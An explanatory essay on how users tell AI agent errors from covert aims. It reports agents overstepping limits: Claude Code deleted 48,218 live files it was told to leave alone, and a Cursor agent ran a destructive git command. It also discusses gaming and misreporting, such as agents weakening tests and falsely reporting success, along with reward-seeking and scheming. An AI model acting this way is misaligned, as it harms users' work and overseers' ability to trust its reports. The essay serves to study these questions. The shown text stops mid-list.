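# When users cannot tell whether an AI system is pursuing its own aims

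## What happens when an AI tool seems to act on its own

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, sending email or running commands, as well as answering questions. People who use agents sometimes find that one has ignored an instruction, undone their work or done something they never asked for. They then have to work out whether the agent made a mistake, misunderstood them or was pursuing an aim of its own. Here, an *own aim* means an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably works towards although its user did not ask for it. The definition does not require the system to be conscious. Evidence on which explanation is right comes from psychology, decades of research on automation, users' own accounts and technical investigations of particular incidents.

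### The deletion of 48,218 files

An incident in early autumn 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. A software developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven repair jobs on software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, make and test the repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment, and the agent began by clearing out the old one. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were old test files that had to be removed anyway and the other 48,218 were the developer's live working files.

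The cause was a kind of Windows folder called a junction, which looks ordinary but points to another location on the same computer. The old mirror contained 614 junctions that pointed back to the live files. The agent had written its own clean-up script, which followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. The script had a safeguard, but it was incomplete, and reports differ on how. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that it covered symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer that Windows handles differently. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes it as covering the junction folders themselves but not the folders nested below them. The script also destroyed the history stored by Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

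The developer could see none of this at the time, only that the agent had been told to leave the files alone and that the files were gone. The developer reportedly reacted with disbelief ("This can't be real"). No report has the developer accusing the agent of disobedience, but the outcome alone did not rule it out. Onlookers disagreed about what had happened. TechRadar wrote of an agent "going rogue" and grouped the case with others in which agents would take any measure to complete a task. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) called it an error caused by misreading the folder structure. Most commenters on Reddit, where the story first appeared, blamed the developer for keeping no remote backup.

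The agent itself reported the damage, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Such a report is much more consistent with an error than with a hidden purpose. However, the account rests on one Reddit post, since deleted, and on the logs its author published.

### Five explanations that can look alike

*Overreach* is action by an agent beyond what its user authorised, whatever the cause. At least five causes can produce behaviour that looks like overreach to the user.

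1. **An unclear instruction, or one followed to the letter.** In an experiment by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, a student told an agent to send an email once it had written it, the agent did so, and the student still thought it should have stopped for a review.
2. **An error.** Claude Code's script had an incomplete safeguard and deleted 48,218 files.
3. **A behaviour that the vendor or another party designed in.** Anthropic's safety software rated one developer's script as risky and automatically switched him to a weaker model, a case that Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes.
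4. **A trained habit that overrides the instruction**, such as finishing the task at any cost. A user of the code editor Cursor asked only for the right wording of a command, and the agent supplied it and then ran a different command that wiped out hours of work.
5. **A stable aim pursued covertly.** An agent that has come to work towards high test scores, say, could quietly weaken the tests and report that the repair had succeeded.

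The example of the weakened tests is hypothetical; the other four come from people's use of real agents. *Misalignment* is the general term for a mismatch between what a system works towards and what its users or developers intend. *Scheming* is an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so accusing a system of scheming is a much narrower charge than saying it did not do what the user said.

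Real cases can also fall into more than one category. Anthropic's software, as designed, replaced the model that developer Sebastien Guillemot was using to work on a script for cleaning up after other agents. The replacement model tested whether the script would block deletion of his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. It correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete. The test's clean-up step then deleted the directory because of an ordinary programming error, the reuse of a variable name. Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger original model might have caught the error, which is plausible but cannot be checked.

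The cause is less clear in the Cursor case. In the post *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user describes losing work to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The user had switched on a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking, and had at some point typed an instruction against destructive commands into a settings box. After the incident, the user found that the box had gone from the interface. The model's trained tendency to press on may explain the lost work, but the vendor's decision about a settings page may also explain it. The user could not tell which from the lost work alone, because choosing between such explanations takes evidence from beyond a single event.

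### Why an agent's actions are hard to foresee

Part of the trouble is that users seldom know what an agent can do. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, defines an autonomous agent as software controlled by a large language model. The software keeps a record across interactions, plans several steps towards a goal the user sets, uses outside tools to carry them out, and can act without human approval at each step. Under this definition, a chatbot has neither the tools nor the record. It can give bad advice about deleting files, but the user still has to type the command.

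An agent's *action space* is the range of things it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that tools set this range, while autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system. For example, a language model that could only describe an investment strategy can buy the shares once it has a trading tool. To know what an agent might do, a user would need to know every tool connected to it and every permission in force, and few people keep track of either.

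Even a full list of tools would not let users predict everything an agent's actions will do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls an agent's surroundings "open", meaning that no complete model of the task captures in advance which things in those surroundings are relevant or what an action will do to them. In the case of the junctions, the effect of a simple command, "Delete the contents of this folder", depended on 614 pointers that the task description apparently did not mention. The paper adds that the effects of an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to undo. Minor actions can also surprise users. When Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students ask an agent for a two-day schedule, eight remarked with surprise that it had also written a file to their folder.

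In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules that produce the behaviour, so odd behaviour can be traced to a line that somebody wrote. Developers instead train the language model inside an agent. In the stage called reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score applies to the output and carries no direct information about why the model produced it, and several different tendencies may earn the same score.

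OpenAI gives a standard example on its alignment research blog. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. During training, nobody could have told that the system had learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, because both behaviours collected the coin every time.

Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. A reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", and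 a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI had not intended this and noticed it only gradually, because no single mention looked like a fault.

A fondness for goblins is harmless, but other tendencies could arise in the same way. For example, graders that reward finished tasks more reliably than restraint could produce an agent that finishes tasks when it should stop. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a further possibility, in which a model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. This is closer to having its own aim than a verbal tic is, because it could direct behaviour across many kinds of task. It would still not be scheming unless the system also concealed it.

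### What each explanation does to trust

Research divides trust into several parts, though people often speak of trust in an AI tool as a single quantity. These parts line up rather well with the five explanations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people in organisations, treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and argued that it rests on three perceptions of that party. *Ability* is the skills that let the party perform in a particular domain. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the trusting person, apart from any selfish gain. The three can vary independently. They also argued that predictability is not enough for trust. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, and they sensibly keep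 bad news from him.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, adapted the scheme of ability, integrity and benevolence to machines. Lee and See replaced ability with *performance*, or what the automation does and how reliably. They replaced integrity with *process*, or how it operates and whether its methods suit the situation. They replaced benevolence with *purpose*, or why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. This helps because users can ask what a program is for without deciding whether it can wish anybody well.

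An error reduces trust in the agent's ability, perhaps only in one domain. After ten good repairs and one disastrous deletion, a developer could reasonably keep trusting the agent with repairs but never let it delete anything again. Following an instruction to the letter damages trust even less, since the agent did as the user asked, but the user becomes less confident that it can work out what they mean. Still, the student who had asked for the email to go out wanted a guardrail against such literal compliance, which is closer to a complaint about the agent's principles.

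A trained habit of overriding instructions is a matter of integrity, or process, and an agent with this habit may still be very good at the work. Pochampally and colleagues note that the quality of an agent's output may not match its respect for the limits of its authorisation. An agent that reliably finishes the job, even by doing what its user has forbidden, is like the predictable boss.

When a behaviour is designed in, it damages users' trust in the tool's purpose, and they blame the vendor more than the model. Lee and See observe that people's trust in a machine's purpose often depends on whether anyone has told them the designer's intent, so a company might lose little trust by announcing a change of model, whereas a silent change looks like contempt for the customer.

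A covert aim removes a system's benevolence, or purpose. It also removes the system's integrity, because its reports no longer match its actions. The system's ability is unaffected, and a capable system can pursue the wrong end more effectively than a clumsy one.

The user, however, does not observe these parts separately. Lee and See describe how people infer a system's process from its performance, and its purpose from its process. The developer first saw the missing files, which are performance, and learned about the process later from the agent's message and the logs. Nobody observes purpose directly. A single bad outcome can therefore lower a person's opinion of a system's skill, methods and goals, even when the facts justify only a lower opinion of its skill.

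### The two mistakes

With so little evidence, a user can see an aim where there is none. Someone who takes the junction deletion for defiance may respond with a sterner instruction, which would not have fixed the flaw in the script, or may give up the tool when a remote backup would have let them recover from its actual fault. A user can also overlook a real aim by treating each odd result as a bug, correcting it, and leaving the system with the same access as before.

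Lee and See draw a related distinction between distrust, which is trusting a machine less than its capabilities warrant, and overtrust, which is trusting it more. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Both groups misjudged what a machine could do. A user can judge correctly how well an agent writes code and still be wrong, in either direction, about what it is working towards.

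## Why odd behaviour looks deliberate, and when that reading is justified

### Motives in moving shapes

People see purposes in things far simpler than a coding agent. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduates a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a side that opened like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, though two students saw birds. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" at the end. Nineteen students told a connected story, commonly about two men and a woman.

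In Heider and Simmel's account, viewers first decide what started a movement. When a triangle and the door moved together, every viewer saw the triangle pushing or pulling the door, because the triangles also moved on their own and the door never did. Once viewers treat a shape as a source of movement, they soon give it a motive too, because a motive connects changes that would otherwise seem unrelated. If this is right, people will look for motives in anything that starts things by itself, even if it has no face. An agent that runs a command nobody typed is therefore more like the triangle than the door, while conventional software is mostly like the door because it acts when somebody prompts it.

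Heider's film of moving shapes is weaker evidence than it may seem that people invent motives out of nothing. According to The Psychologist, Heider wrote in his 1983 autobiography that he had thought of the small triangle and the disc as a pair of lovers or friends while planning the action, so his viewers were partly recovering a plot he had put there.

### The wish to predict

People see minds in some things that move by themselves and not in others, and the same person may shout at a printer one day and calmly change its cartridge the next. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed three factors to explain this variation. *Elicited agent knowledge* is the knowledge about humans that a thing brings to mind. People know themselves better than anything else, so a human shape, a voice or a fluent first-person sentence prompts them to reason from that knowledge. *Sociality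 motivation* is the wish for company, which should lead lonely people to see more mind in pets and gadgets. *Effectance motivation* is the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, and it matters most when a tool misbehaves.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) sets out how effectance motivation could lead to anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike mental states to something that is not human. When a thing does something unexpected, its user wants to know what it will do next but does not understand the mechanism. The user has detailed and readily available knowledge of how people behave, so they use that knowledge and credit the thing with an intention. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) offers three compatible reasons why this makes the behaviour seem to make sense. An intention ties separate events into a pattern.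 If the user has identified it correctly, it also helps them predict what the thing will do. Finally, the user is reasoning from a familiar case, themselves, to an unfamiliar one, which is ordinary induction.

The theory predicts that people will attribute more mind to a tool when it is erratic than when it is reliable, more when they stand to gain from predicting it, and less when they control it themselves. A general tendency to see minds everywhere would not predict these differences. Experiments with computers and robots have largely supported the predictions. Waytz and colleagues add that if another concept fits the case better, the wish to understand may lead people to that concept instead. For example, a Windows engineer who saw files vanish through a junction might think of junctions before defiance. Waytz and colleagues also distinguish anthropomorphism from ordinary talk about traits,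 since a person can call a computer sluggish without attributing any mental state to it.

Waytz acknowledges that it is unclear whether explaining a system in human terms gives people real control or only the feeling of it. Such explanations may also change what people expect. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people think its trends were more likely to continue. A developer who decides that an agent resents instructions feels that the behaviour is explained, expects more defiance, and may never check how the clean-up script handles folders.

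Waytz illustrates the habit with the tiger that attacked Roy, of the entertainers Siegfried and Roy, on stage in Las Vegas in 2003. People said that the tiger had gone crazy, and the comedian Chris Rock replied that it "went tiger", meaning that it had behaved as tigers do. An agent that has learned in training to finish the job at any cost is similar. Its unwelcome conduct is typical of that kind of system and doesn't come from a change in its aims.

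### Breaking a rule as evidence of a mind

A tool that ignores an instruction has broken a rule as well as surprised its user, and people treat broken rules as informative. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, explain why with the example of academic dress. When a speaker wears a black gown at a graduation, nobody infers a love of gowns, because the rules of the occasion explain it. When someone wears the same gown in a café, observers need a psychological explanation, such as a wish to look scholarly. Rules give people reasons to comply, so compliance reveals little about a person, while a breach reveals that the person had some other reason that outweighed them. An observer should therefore revise an initial guess about someone's state of mind much more after a breach than after compliance.

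Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial. In his story, a vice-president tells a company chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he cares only about profit, and approves it. Of the people asked, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally.

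Uttich and Lombrozo suspected that the broken rule mattered more than the harm. They gave each of 300 students one of several stories. Some students read one of two versions in which the industry's standard allowed a risk of environmental harm of up to 45 percent or up to 5 percent. In both versions, the programme carried a 25 percent risk and the harm happened. Students found it more appropriate to call an outcome intentional when it broke the standard. The effect was comparable when the rule concerned something as minor as the colour of a product.

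*Beyond Programming* (2019), by McCurry, Harrison and colleagues including Joanna Korman, applied the argument to robots. Following a rule can be mere habit, but a robot that breaks one might seem to need a reason of its own. The paper's test did not support this, since viewers saw a mind in rule-following robots at least as readily as in rule-breaking ones.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes two rival explanations for why people see a mind in robots that cheat at games. One is that humans evolved a "cheating detector" to protect themselves from exploitation. The other is a negativity bias, which leads people to attribute bad outcomes to an outside agent. These explanations predict that different AI failures will look deliberate. A cheating detector should respond only when the AI breaks a rule and gains something at the user's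 expense, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it was failing. With a negativity bias, a loss is enough, even if the AI broke no rule. If breaking any norm makes behaviour look deliberate, then ignoring any instruction should be enough. The study's results favour cheating as the trigger, because people did not clearly attribute more agency to a robot that swore at players or insulted them.

The norm argument may also fail for AI agents, because a breach reveals a motive only if the agent knew the rule and knew that the act would break it. Knobe's chairman knew about the harm in advance. Claude Code had been instructed to leave the original files alone, but it had put a safeguard in its script, which suggests that it expected those files to survive. In the Cursor case, the settings box was gone, so the instruction against destructive commands may never have reached the model.

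### Surprises in the cockpit

Pilots faced a version of this problem decades before people delegated work to language models. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) list questions that crews ask when describing incidents with automated flight controls, including "What is it doing now?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" An *automation surprise* is a user's confusion about what an automated system did or why, and it can occur even when the system worked exactly as its designers intended.

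The problem starts when the flight crew is wrong about what the system is set up to do. A pilot may enter a command that would suit one mode while the system is in another. The system can also change mode by itself, in response to the pilot's inputs, its internal logic and the flying conditions. The cockpit displays show data about the change, but crews generally don't notice it there. They notice when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, which may be long after the original cause.

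Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise users when three conditions hold: it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user does not fully understand how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. AI agents often meet all three. A user may give one instruction and return an hour later to a finished job and a very long log. Sebastien Guillemot ran into something very close to a cockpit mode change when Anthropic's software interpreted his input and switched him to a weaker model on that basis.

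This theory predicts when people will be surprised, and effectance motivation helps to explain why some of them then suspect a motive. Woods and Sarter quote a joke that connects the two by defining an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user must "think of it as a quirky, but powerful, person". They think the failure behind an accident typically lies in the coordination between pilot and automation, and that the remedy is better feedback. They are unimpressed by the usual argument over which of the two to blame. The argument over who was to blame for the deleted files was much like it.

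### When the intentional reading is earned

None of these theories implies that an impression of purpose is false. Someone who suspects that a tool has an aim merely because it was erratic and the loss was painful may still be right.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to judge such cases in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when we predict that a dropped laptop will hit the floor. The *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will behave as designed, as when someone sets an alarm clock for seven and expects it to ring then without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. In the passage that Waytz quotes, Dennett describes how to use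 it: work out what the thing ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Chess programs are the standard example. Nobody could predict a program's moves from its electronics, and few opponents know its code well enough to use the design stance. But someone who assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules can often narrow its next move to a few options.

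Dennett argues that the intentional stance is justified when it predicts better than the alternatives. He gives a lectern as a case where it is not. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anyone could have predicted that without attributing beliefs to it.

The junction deletion fails the same test. If Claude Code had wanted the developer's files gone, we would expect it to delete them by any means it had, and probably to keep quiet. On the design-stance account, a script followed junctions, so files on the far side of a junction would be deleted while files elsewhere survived, and the same script would do the same on anybody's computer. This account is more precise, and it is consistent with the agent reporting the damage itself. The design stance is harder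 to apply when the odd behaviour arises inside the trained model, because nobody specified that behaviour line by line. The intentional stance is then both more useful and more tempting.

Critics object that successfully predicting a system's behaviour does not show that the system has a goal. We can predict what a thermostat will do by assuming it wants the room at 20 degrees. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse like an intelligent person but only look up its answers. Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and two systems that behave identically may produce it in different ways.

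Dennett replied that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable in this way. He placed the thermostat at the bottom of a scale and a person near the top, with no particular point where real goals begin. He also imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss something real, namely that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. Nobody could build the table for Block's machine, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast with their length. Anything that did converse this well would therefore need more sophisticated inner workings than a table.

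A user who has lost files can ignore much of this dispute. Whether a system has an aim of its own depends only on its behaviour, so Dennett and his critics could agree on whether it has one. But part of the objection still holds, because different goals can fit all the behaviour anyone has seen equally well. With OpenAI's game-playing system, for example, only moving the coin could have shown which goal it had learned.

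### Why one action rarely settles the matter

At one point in Heider and Simmel's film, the disc enters the rectangle. Of the 14 students in the first group who explained this movement, 11 said the disc was hiding or running for shelter, two thought the large triangle had pushed it in, and one thought it did not want to be with the large triangle. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers cannot infer a motive from a movement alone and have to rely on surrounding events. They compare this to seeing two animals run in file through high grass, where an observer would say that a dog behind a rabbit is chasing it but that a small rabbit behind a big one is following. When another group of students watched the film backwards, their stories ranged from an escape from jail to a quarrel between parents over a child.

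Unlike the film's viewers, people who use an AI agent can sometimes arrange what happens next. The five explanations of overreach lead to different expectations about what the agent will do.

| Explanation | After a block | At an obstacle | In its reports | In varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or literal instruction | Stops or asks | Looks for another way only if the wording seems to allow it | Describes openly what it did | Changes when the wording changes |
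| Error | Fails, or repeats the same step | Makes no special search for another route | Open, though possibly mistaken | Recurs only where the same fault comes into play |
| Designed-in behaviour | Does whatever the design provides for | Does whatever the design provides for | May be silent, but the vendor can explain it | Appears for everyone who meets the trigger |
| Trained habit | Often tries again | Often finds another route to a finished task | Mostly open, perhaps too rosy | The same manner of working across many tasks |
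| Covert aim | Tries again, perhaps when nobody is looking | Finds another route to an outcome nobody requested | Hides or misdescribes what matters | The same unrequested outcome across different tasks |

Persistence after a block is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a simple retry loop also persists, as does an agent that has mistaken a refusal for a temporary fault. It is stronger evidence if the user has explained the refusal and the agent tries again for the same outcome during a later, unrelated job.

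Working around an obstacle has long seemed a better sign of a goal. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that iron filings drawn to a magnet will stay pressed against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, soon finds a way over it, changing his method to reach the same goal. But an AI agent that cannot use one command and finds another may only be trying to finish the user's task, as a trained habit of persistence would lead it to do. A more telling check is to change the task so that it no longer needs the forbidden step, and see whether the agent takes that step anyway.

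Silence is easy to mistake for concealment. Woods and Sarter describe how cockpit automation can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can do. Nothing in the system is working to deceive them. Evidence of concealment would be a report that departs from the logs in a way that protects the outcome, or different conduct when the agent has reason to think that nobody will check. Even a false report can have an innocent explanation, since training that rewards successful-sounding reports could produce an agent that overstates its success with no further plan.

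The best way to rule out a one-off fault is to check whether the same outcome recurs in varied situations. Few ordinary users can do this, because it means rerunning the task with different wording, files and permissions. Recurrence alone does not show that a system is pursuing an aim; there must also be some sign of pursuit, such as working around an obstacle. Goblins turned up in ChatGPT's metaphors across many kinds of conversation, but nobody has reported a model working around an obstacle to mention them.

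### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such observations. It starts from the odds of a hypothesis before an observation and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

To take hypothetical numbers, suppose a user starts with odds of 1 to 99, or a 1 percent probability, that an agent has its own aim behind some odd behaviour.

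1. The user finds that the agent worked round a block. If this is 20 times likelier with an own aim than without one, the odds become 20 to 99. The probability is 20/119, or about 17 percent.
2. The user then finds that the agent hid the result. If this is 10 times likelier with an own aim, the odds become 200 to 99. The probability is 200/299, or about 67 percent.

After two observations, a user could go from near-certainty that nothing sinister had happened to thinking it more likely than not that something had. By itself, hiding the result would have raised that probability to only about 9 percent.

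Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis. This means that if we already knew whether the agent had an aim of its own, learning that it worked round the block would not change the chance that it also hid the result. Real cases often violate this assumption. For example, an agent that cannot write to the project folder might save its output to a temporary folder that the user never opens, which would both get round the block and put the result out of sight. If, given the workaround, hiding is only twice as likely for an agent with its own aim as for one without, the final odds that the agent has its own aim are 40 to 99, a probability of about 29 percent.

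The likelihood ratios also depend on the alternative explanation. "No own aim" covers four explanations, and a workaround that would be very odd as a plain error is ordinary for an agent with a trained habit of persisting. If the user knows that this model tends to persist, the ratio of 20 might fall to 2, and the same two observations would then put the probability at about 17 percent. Someone who accepts the original ratios but starts at odds of 1 to 999 also ends at about 17 percent. Two people can therefore reason soundly from the same log and still disagree.

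An apology should barely change a user's estimate of how likely an agent is to have its own aim. Suppose that an agent with no aim of its own apologises 95 times in 100 when its user confronts it, and that an agent with one apologises 90 times in 100, because its training rewarded apologies or because seeming sorry helps it to carry on. The likelihood ratio is 90/95, so a 67 percent probability that the agent has its own aim falls to about 66 percent. Uttich and Lombrozo's point about the graduation gown applies here too, because the occasion calls for an apology and so the apology is weak evidence about the agent. Whether users can believe an agent's explanation of its reasons is a separate question.

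A specific report of damage can be much better evidence than an apology that an agent has no covert aim, particularly if the agent volunteers the report and the user can check it. If an agent with a covert aim would volunteer such a report only a tenth as often as an agent without one, the report lowers the odds of a covert aim from 1 to 99 to 1 to 990, or about 0.1 percent. Claude Code's message to the developer was evidence of this kind because it disclosed the loss, and it would have been just as informative if it had expressed no regret.

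## Experiments on when people see intentions in machines

Psychologists have tested these theories using computers, alarm clocks, game-playing robots and characters in short written stories. In most of the tests, researchers changed one feature of a machine's behaviour, kept the rest the same, and checked whether people described the machine differently. Unlike a user's account of a single incident, such an experiment can show what causes people to see purpose in a machine.

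### Unpredictable computers and gadgets

Six studies by Waytz and colleagues tested whether the wish to understand and predict a machine leads people to see a mind in it. In the first, a survey, 49 undergraduates marked on one line how often their computers gave them trouble and on another how far the computer appeared to have "a mind of its own". Those who reported more trouble tended to see more of a mind, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a second group of 63, who were asked whether the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. Reported trouble was associated with about 27 percent of the variation in answers about minds in the first group and 12 percent in the second.

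The survey does not show that the faults caused the impression. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that people with troublesome computers may have owned them longer or know less about them, and that a malfunction is unpleasant as well as unexpected.

The second study dealt with this by describing the same gadgets in two ways. Thirty-two people read about 30 robotic devices, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, it just did one or the other. Each person read the unpredictable version for half the gadgets and the predictable version for the other half. They then rated how much each gadget had intentions, free will, consciousness and similar traits, after being told to take the questions literally. On a scale from 1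 ("not at all") to 7, unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and predictable ones 1.69.

Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so most people denied that the gadgets had minds, but a little less firmly when the gadget was unpredictable. They were also judging devices they had never used, from descriptions a few sentences long, and had not experienced any problems with them. The unpredictable Clocky also takes a choice away from its owner, so the study cannot separate the effect of erratic behaviour from the effect of losing control. The theory predicts that both should matter, but they don't always occur together in an AI agent, which may do the same unwanted thing every time and so be predictable but still outside the user's control.

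One simple alternative explanation is that people think of humans as unpredictable, so the word "unpredictable" itself brings humans to mind. Waytz and colleagues tested this with 39 other people, and 62 percent said predictable movement was more typical of a human.

In one of two further studies that used robots, visitors to a science museum in Chicago put ten yes-or-no questions of their own to what they believed was the operating system of the humanoid robot Asimo. The answers were random, but some visitors received equal numbers of yes and no, while others received the same answer eight times out of ten. Visitors who received the even split saw more mind in the robot than the others did, but the difference between them and those who mostly heard "yes" was not statistically significant.

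In the other robot study, everyone watched the same six clips of a robot, each of which stopped before the action ended. In one clip, a person hits the robot, and the clip stops before showing whether it strikes back. Some viewers had to predict what came next and earned a dollar for each correct prediction. They saw more mind in the robot than viewers who only watched. Because both groups saw the same behaviour and only their motivation differed, this is the best evidence in the series that wanting to predict a machine itself leads people to see more mind in it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the paid viewers also tended to rate the robot as more efficient, and the analysis did not establish that payment affected ratings of mind more than ratings of other qualities.

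| What differed | People | Scale | Mind rating when less predictable, or when viewers had more reason to predict | Mind rating in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of gadgets | 32 | 1–7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Description of gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 1–5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Asimo's mix of answers | 55 | 1–5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |
| Payment for predicting a robot | 63 | 1–7 | 2.20 | 1.65 |

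The direction is the same each time, but no average reaches the middle of its scale.

### Whether people mean it

People may only be speaking figuratively when they say that a machine has a mind of its own. In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79 percent of people scolded their computers when the machines failed and 73 percent cursed them, though presumably few thought the computer was listening. The third study used brain imaging to look for evidence that people mean more than a figure of speech. Twenty-three volunteers memorised which gadgets were unpredictable, then lay in a scanner and rated how much each one had a mind of its own.

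The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and neighbouring anterior cingulate, at the front of the brain near the midline. Earlier research had linked this area to thinking about other people's minds. Areas associated with watching living things move, or with registering surprise, showed no such difference. Activity in the area also rose and fell with activity in other regions used in thinking about minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that the talk of minds "may not be mere metaphor".

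This partly answers the worry, but the researchers note that the area also helps process rewards and monitor outcomes, so its activity alone does not reveal what somebody is thinking. The volunteers were also answering a question about minds throughout, so the scans cannot show whether an unpredictable gadget would have made them think of a mind without that question.

The last study tested the reverse: whether thinking of something as humanlike makes people feel they understand it better. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot called Kismet that makes facial expressions, Clocky, and some moving shapes. They were told to think of two of these as humanlike and to describe the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanlike pair better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study measured this feeling but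 did not check anyone's predictions.

### Robots that cheat

Another line of experiments, mostly from Yale University, used robots that appeared to take something from the people playing against them, whereas an unpredictable alarm clock has nothing to gain from its owner.

Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. For some players, Nico falsely declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost or tied. For others, it also changed its hand to the winning gesture. According to Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, players who got only the false declaration took it for a malfunction, while those who saw the gesture change took it for cheating, engaged more with the robot, and attributed more agency to it. Attributing agency here means roughly treating the robot as something that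 acts for reasons of its own.

Both versions ended with the robot claiming a round it had not won, so the claimed result alone cannot explain the difference. *RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, draws the same contrast from earlier research, noting that people can judge deceptive actions in a game as deliberate but verbal deception as unintentional. If this carries over to AI agents, users would probably be much more suspicious of an agent that rewrote the tests than of one that falsely reported that they had passed, which they would readily dismiss as a bug. But the false report may be the more serious sign if it conceals what the agent did.

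When a robot changes its gesture to win, players might be reacting to the unexpected movement, the broken rule or the win. To separate these possibilities, Litoiu and colleagues (2015) had a robot change its gesture to turn a loss into a win, a win into a loss, or either into a tie. Yasuda and colleagues report that players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. According to the Yale team's report to its funder, hosted on Grantome, a robot that switched from a winning gesture to a losing one did not trigger an impression of agency at all.

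This is a problem for any theory that relies on surprise alone. A player who throws away a won game is at least as unexpected as one who steals a lost game, so going by the gadget results, people should talk about its mind at least as much. Perhaps people infer an intention only when they can think of one that fits. A wish to win would readily explain stealing a game, but there is no obvious wish that would explain throwing one away.

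Yasuda and colleagues next tested whether other bad behaviour has the same effect as cheating. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot, which a researcher controlled from outside the room. Between rounds 11 and 20, the first two times the robot lost, it did one of four things, with 20 people in each group:

- changed its gesture and declared that it had won
- swore
- told the player that they still "suck" at the game
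- paused to stretch its hand, as a control

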